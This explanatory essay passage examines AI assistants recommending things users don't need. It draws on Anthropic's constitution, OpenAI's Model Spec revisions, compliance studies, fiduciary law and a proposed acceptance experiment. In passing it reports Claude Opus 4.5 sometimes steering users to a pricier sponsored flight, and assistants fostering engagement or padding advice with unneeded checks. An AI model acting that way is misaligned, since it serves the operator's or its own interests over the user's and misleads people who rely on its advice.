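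OpenAI made answers shorter on Free and Go, the plans with ads, where it has the most to gain from longer conversations. This is some evidence against a simple engagement motive, though shorter answers also save computing on users who pay little or nothing. The release notes don't give the number of unneeded recommendations before and after the change, and an assistant can drop the teaser while still recommending the battery test.

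### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may have no wish to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills may not endorse relying on Claude in the same way.

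Anthropic illustrates unrequested suggestions with a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug. Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them, because the programmer probably wants the whole program to work. This is a sensible line between advice and action. But the example covers only real faults that Claude has noticed. It doesn't justify bringing up the driver's battery, since nothing in her message points to it, or listing everything else that could conceivably be wrong.

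Anthropic also argues that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs. If so, a rule meant to prevent under-recommendation in one area could cause over-recommendation in others.

The constitution protects users less against operators. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but should give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instruction could be. A request to favour sponsoring airlines has an obvious business reason, and an expensive ticket is a modest harm. Anthropic reserves some protections for users that operators can't remove, but a model could still follow the general rule about operators and suggest the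 more expensive flight, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is the more direct promise about business motives, but its strength depends on how the company defines "non-beneficial". A company that treats return visits as a sign of usefulness could count most of the time people spend as beneficial.

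OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also by OpenAI, presents the new version as a guide to good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. One of its five central values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who compared the two versions, writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new one is similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

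In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model may raise facts or consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how this should work for a user who once asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check once, then place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. The new text also limits what agents may do on their own initiative. In another example, an agent booking a business trip proposes a $4,000 ceiling and a 24-hour limit, and must not exceed them even if that would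 help the user.

These limits may be looser now that users can override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The rule used to be at the "root" level, which nobody can override, and is now at the "user" level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes that it may make little practical difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask what the user would endorse on reflection, and both warn against paternalism. Anthropic writes more about dependence on the assistant, while OpenAI relies more on a ranking of whose instructions take priority. OpenAI (2025) explained that it gives developers broad latitude partly because those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. Competition may limit excessive restrictions because users notice them, but it probably won't limit unneeded recommendations, since these usually go unnoticed.

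Written rules help only if models follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports. In its own tests of an earlier version, OpenAI reports overall compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic promises to report Claude's departures from the constitution in the documents it publishes with each model.

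*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used language models as judges, and the model versions it tested are now out of date. Neither its overall figures nor OpenAI's measure how often a model recommends something its user doesn't need.

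### What the law requires

Legal duties to act in a client's interest mostly come with particular professions and licences, so a general assistant asked about brakes or savings probably owes its user no such duty in late 2026. A registered American investment adviser does owe one, even if software produces the advice. These duties seem to help where they apply. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) found that they shifted American brokers towards products with better returns. Rules against deceptive selling apply more widely, because they bind a company whatever tool it uses to sell. American law prohibits deceptive practices in general, and European law prohibits paid promotion disguised as neutral content. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. An operator that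 hid a commission behind seemingly neutral advice could therefore be liable. But if an assistant truthfully tells a driver that batteries sometimes fail and suggests a test, and nobody is paying for the suggestion, it is hard to call that deceptive, even if the test is useless.

### If users accept the suggestions, don't they want them?

People who distrust all these remedies can object that users are adults. If drivers keep accepting the longer list, perhaps they value thoroughness, and a researcher who calls the extra checks excess is substituting her own taste for theirs. The objection has some force, because need includes peace of mind. A driver who understands that a battery test is unlikely to find anything, and wants it anyway so she can stop worrying, may be right to have it.

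When a user can judge what she is getting, bears the cost herself and can easily say no, her acceptance is good evidence that the recommendation was useful. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code, runs it and still has it in his program a month later probably wanted it. Acceptance is poor evidence when the user has to take the adviser's word that she needs what was recommended, when an insurer pays, or when the assistant goes ahead unless she objects.

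Decision aids in medicine offer a way to tell these cases apart. They are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and the chances of benefit and harm. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2017) reviewed 105 trials and found that patients who used them were somewhat less likely to choose major elective surgery. Some patients who would otherwise have agreed to an operation evidently didn't want it once they knew more.

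An operator could run the same experiment on the battery check. It would tell a random half of drivers that the check costs 5 and finds a fault about once in 100 cases, then compare how many in each half book it. If 60% accept without this information and 55% with it, most of them do want the check. If acceptance drops to 10%, most were relying on the assistant's recommendation. The experiment also needs a third group, to whom the assistant never mentions the battery, because some drivers who want reassurance may have started to worry only when they saw the battery on the list.
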